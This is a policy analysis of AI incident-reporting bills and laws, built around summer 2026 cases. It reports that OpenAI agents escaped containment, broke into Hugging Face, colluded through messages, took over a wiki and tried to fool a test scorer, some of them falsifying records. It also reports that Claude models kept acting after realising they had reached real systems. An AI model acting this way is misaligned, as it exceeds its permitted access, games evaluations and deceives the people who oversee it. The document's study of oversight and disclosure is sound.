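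H.R. 9477, the U.S. Congress bill titled the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is much stricter. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models and developers to cover. Those developers would have to report an event within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that it had happened. Reportable events include a model's attempts to escape human control and credible attempts to steal its weights. Developers would also have to report some abilities that nobody had yet misused, such as the ability to help substantially with making biological weapons or to automate AI research unprompted. The department could fine a developer up to $2 million per violation, counting each day of a continuing violation separately.

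The bill also covers some near misses. A developer would have to report one if serious harm was likely and only luck, or something else unrelated to its own safeguards, prevented it. For example, if a user got a model to design a dangerous pathogen but lacked the skill to make it, the developer would have to report this. If the developer's filter had blocked the design, this clause would not require a report. The rule limits the number of reports, but it leaves out cases that show which safeguards work and how often attackers test them.

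The bill would protect developers in return for compulsory reports. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use the information to regulate or penalise the developer, except for breaking the reporting rules. Injured people could still sue using evidence from elsewhere. The department could share reports with other agencies and act on them to prevent harm, but the bill does not create a way to pass lessons to other developers.

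The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9333 by 29 to 0. H.R. 9477 went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June with Moran as its only sponsor (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. The House then recessed until after the November elections (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, 2026).

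The FRONTIER Act, a later bill with sponsors from both parties, would require reports within 72 hours. Three of the bill's four reporting triggers apply even if no harm has occurred, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary. The bill was also before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

### Seven design choices and two aims

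Much of the disagreement among these laws and bills comes from their different aims. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries and identified seven dimensions on which the systems differ. Choices that help people learn from failures often make it harder to hold anyone responsible, and vice versa.

| Dimension | Choice that usually suits learning | Choice that usually suits accountability |
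|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Prevent a repeat | Hold someone responsible for harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Anyone who saw the problem, to a body that can't punish them | Companies, victims and the public, to a regulator |
| Type of incident: safety, security or rights | Any | Any |
| Level of risk | Flaws and near misses as well as harm | Mostly serious harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Compulsory |
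| Anonymity | Confidential, with names removed before sharing | Companies named to the regulator, with anonymity available to victims and witnesses |
| What happens afterwards | Analysis and shared warnings | Audits, corrective orders and penalties |

How serious an incident must be before it has to be reported affects how much others can learn. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and about 82% caused none. A law that required reports only of major harm would have missed nearly all of them. But penalties for failing to report near misses could encourage companies to stop looking for them.

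Choosing who receives reports creates a similar conflict. A body like NASA hears about more mistakes than a regulator does, but it can't force anyone to correct them. Regulators may also avoid inviting reports that would make their own supervision look poor.

Legal protection encourages reporting but can keep evidence from an injured person. In a survey of health-care providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if nobody could obtain the reports for a lawsuit, though the survey did not measure actual reporting. Under H.R. 9477, an injured person with no other way to get the developer's logs could struggle to prove a case.

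NASA's scheme avoids full anonymity so that analysts can phone the people who submit reports. Full anonymity also hinders accountability, because a regulator may find it hard to act on an unsigned accusation.

The type of incident mainly affects what the recipient of a report can publish. Details of a security flaw may help attackers, whereas details of a safety failure may help other developers avoid repeating it. One event can involve both, for example when a jailbreak leads to physical damage. A reporting system that covers both therefore needs people who can decide which details to release.

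Some choices require less compromise because vague rules are bad for both aims. When US car safety rules were unclear about which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the same problems the regulator had identified. Clearer definitions would have helped the regulator act and engineers find the problem sooner.

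Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and accountability because of the other conflicts. Neither US House bill would create both a confidential system for learning and a compulsory one for accountability. H.R. 9333 provides for voluntary reports but doesn't protect them, while H.R. 9477 makes reports compulsory but would barely let regulators use them against the company.

However, separate reporting systems can multiply. In the United States, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Members of the public may not know about any of them. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. Most complaints about AI will probably go to the company that runs the chatbot, which may not have trained the model.

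A single point of contact could make it easier to report AI incidents. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of oil spills, railroad accidents and other emergencies and sends each one to the right agency. A version for AI would need to tell people, before they describe what happened, whether their report will go to a confidential system or to a regulator.

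## The hacking incidents of summer 2026: who disclosed what, and who investigated

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Over the following months, the public learned about this and several similar failures from Hugging Face, the developers, investigators OpenAI had given access, and uninvited researchers.

### From the first warning signs to disclosure

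| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an AI agent |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models reached the systems of three organisations |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
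| 4 September | Outside researchers reveal that OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German wiki |

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the agents' messages or what they meant. They fixed the faults they could see, and the tests resumed.

Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the break-in when it announced it, Willison recounts. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July. That was quick, but Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Someone might well have traced the attack to OpenAI even if the company had not disclosed it.

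ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the incident for others to study. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed, while OpenAI's own update that week had seven bullet points, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its full account four weeks later.

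Other developers can learn from that account. OpenAI had not run its monitoring of agents' written reasoning on these tests. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The test also seems to have encouraged cheating. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Other developers could look for impossible tasks in their own tests, or reward models for stopping when they meet one.

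### The German wiki

In the wiki incident, researchers published first and OpenAI confirmed its part afterwards. The agents had left about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a site for programmers, and used it to swap answers to test questions, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). OpenAI said it was "past time" for standards on reporting such behaviour and promised a framework within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

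According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), the researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about the wiki by June and took steps to cut off access. If they are right, OpenAI went more than two months without disclosing a failure that outsiders had not yet noticed. The letter also quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

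### Anthropic's and Meta's incidents

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing its own records of 141,006 hacking test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached real systems, which belonged to three organisations, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. That is about one run in 23,500, counting only the cases the review caught. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on even after recognising that it had probably reached a real system.

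OpenAI's models got past containment restrictions that were in place, whereas Anthropic's used a connection that should not have existed. A developer that learned only from Anthropic's case might check its network settings and conclude that it was safe.

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence that a company will report failures nobody else has publicised. But it came nine days after OpenAI's, when journalists and officials were already asking about such incidents, and three days before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, an online commentary, argues that people know about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents happened to attack another company.

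The public learned of some failures at Meta from METR's *Frontier Risk Report* in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An outside body that collects cases from several companies can show that a problem is widespread without waiting for a victim to complain, but it depends on the companies' willingness to share them.

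### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let in three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of their access in unusual detail. They spent six days on site, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

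OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. Almost everything the team read dated from 7 July or later, so in practice it studied one week. The scope excluded the agents' messages in training since May, their intrusion into OpenAI's own network after 13 July, and OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs.

Within that week, the investigators had access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure data directly, so they had to ask staff for what they wanted.

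This made it important to check whether anything was missing. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and added a broader set after the investigators pointed out the limits of the first. The team then drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each. It estimated from this sample that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts had small gaps. This is a good method for evaluators who can't search a company's systems themselves, but it could not reveal activity missing from both the messages and the transcripts, all of which came from OpenAI.

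### What the investigators found, and what they could not

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. The main discovery by Wijk and colleagues was that most of the attacking agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Cotra explained to readers that the agents were not primarily after answer keys, as Platformer reported. A developer that believed OpenAI's explanation might just hide its answers better, which would do little about agents that try to corrupt the scoring.

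The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway.

They could not say how training had produced this behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreed questions excluded all three, which probably matter most to anyone judging whether OpenAI's next model will be safer.

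The findings also rely heavily on AI. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data for some time, and another invented differences between two datasets. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that the model deliberately misled them about those agents, but they could not rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts contained small entries that the agents had falsified.

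### Disputes over the terms

OpenAI had broad rights to redact the report. The private version had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed the team to publish thirty. It also removed some details about the main model's training and use. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but a team with a legal right of access might have phrased some things more bluntly.

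Politicians criticized the terms of the investigation and OpenAI's disclosures. Senator Richard Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit". He asked whether it had refused the investigators any information and whether it had given them data about the wiki. Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its own report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). When Representative Greg Casar sent OpenAI questions, its answer pointed to the METR and Redwood investigation. In a follow-up letter, his office called the answer insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for.

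Wijk and colleagues defend the exercise as an excellent precedent because OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions and invited them back twice when they found gaps, which greatly improved the report. This is convincing about OpenAI's cooperation within the agreed scope, but it does not answer the complaint about who chose that scope, since the NTSB would not let an airline decide which week of its records to examine.

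### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

The day before Wijk's team arrived, METR had published a proposal for how to investigate such incidents. Under this proposal, developers would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehaved, and independent researchers would lead or closely review an inquiry into the worst ones. Investigators would establish what the agents did and why, trace the behaviour to its origins in training, and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could give the public basic facts sooner.

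| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the main model |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Retrain without parts of the data to see what changes | Out of scope |
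| Judge the planned remedies | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site |

The investigation at OpenAI was therefore closer to METR's quick first inquiry than to the full version. Retraining a leading model to test one explanation would be expensive, and a company could reasonably object to doing so for every incident. Searching the training records costs much less and might have shown whether OpenAI had rewarded similar cheating before. OpenAI reports that it had. It says that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced it, but no outsider has checked this.

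Anthropic has since asked METR to investigate its incidents, according to TechFeed. After the Hugging Face disclosures, a group of experts called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, Common Dreams reported.

### Whether the law required a report

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms (quoted in draft guidance, European Commission, 2025), and California has its own list. Based on the published facts, few of these clauses clearly fit the Hugging Face break-in.

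| Clause | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Almost certainly not | It covers only high-risk systems |
| EU, Article 55: death or serious harm to health | No | No known injuries |
| Article 55: serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable for property | Agents took over servers, but any lasting damage is unclear |
| Article 55: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not | Hugging Face contained the attack |
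| Article 55: violation of fundamental-rights law | Unclear | It depends on what was in the private data the agents obtained |
| EU Code of Practice: serious security breach | Arguable | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster, but there is no report of stolen weights |
| California: catastrophic harm | No | Far below the law's threshold |
| California: death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with weights | No | Nobody was hurt |
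| California: dangerous deception of the developer | Arguable | The agents falsified some records |
| New York | No | The law takes effect in January 2027 |

The California clause on deception comes closest in American law to covering the incident. It exempts deception in tests meant to provoke deception, but this test measured hacking. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and not the company's staff, which is what Wijk and colleagues found. It could also deny that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, although it has called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. A September story in Fortune (2026) said that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. That is probably right for most of what happened, but the deception clause leaves some doubt.

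H.R. 9477 would have left less room for argument, because its triggers include attempts to escape human control.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a further dispute over whether the EU's AI Act applies to testing at all. The Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, considers it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as a product in service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The exemption is harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, than for the research model that did most of the damage.

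Little is known about the reports the companies made. OpenAI filed one with the Commission about the wiki, but a spokesman would not give the date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the agents had used the wiki in the spring, and Article 55 requires companies to report without undue delay. For the break-ins, an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had informed it privately before going public, which could mean a formal report or a phone call. Because California keeps its reports confidential, outsiders can't readily find out whether anyone filed one there.

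### The regulators' responses

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission now plans formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

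On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission sent both companies legal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Axios. By then the agency had confirmed that it was investigating them and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

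Regulators do not appear to be punishing the two companies for their openness, although the inquiries followed their disclosures. Hawley wrote that he was opening his Senate inquiry in response to OpenAI's own findings, but he objected to the company's conduct and its redactions. The AI Office sent its formal requests after deciding that it had received too little information. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI did, so silence might not have kept that case hidden. The FTC is also looking at companies that made no comparable disclosure, and no regulator has yet fined either company over these incidents.

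Anthropic's case will be more informative because the company looked for its own failures, published them and may still face a formal investigation. A fine might be justified, since three organisations suffered intrusions, but other companies could take it as a reason not to search their old test records. There is no direct evidence that any company has avoided such a search. Bot Mutiny reports that the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, has told the Commission that many incidents may be going unreported.

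### Changes at other developers

OpenAI made the clearest changes. It paused some training, and now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in all tests and reinforcement learning runs that involve tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also told the maker of the affected software about the security holes its agents had found. Sharing this information can protect other companies that use the software, whether or not they train models.

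There is much less evidence about other developers. Anthropic's review of its test records may have been a response to OpenAI's disclosure, as may both companies' September pledges to admit outside evaluators, but the dates alone don't prove it. There is little public evidence that Google, Meta or the makers of Grok have searched old test runs for similar escapes, removed impossible tasks or extended monitoring to internal tests because of what happened at OpenAI.
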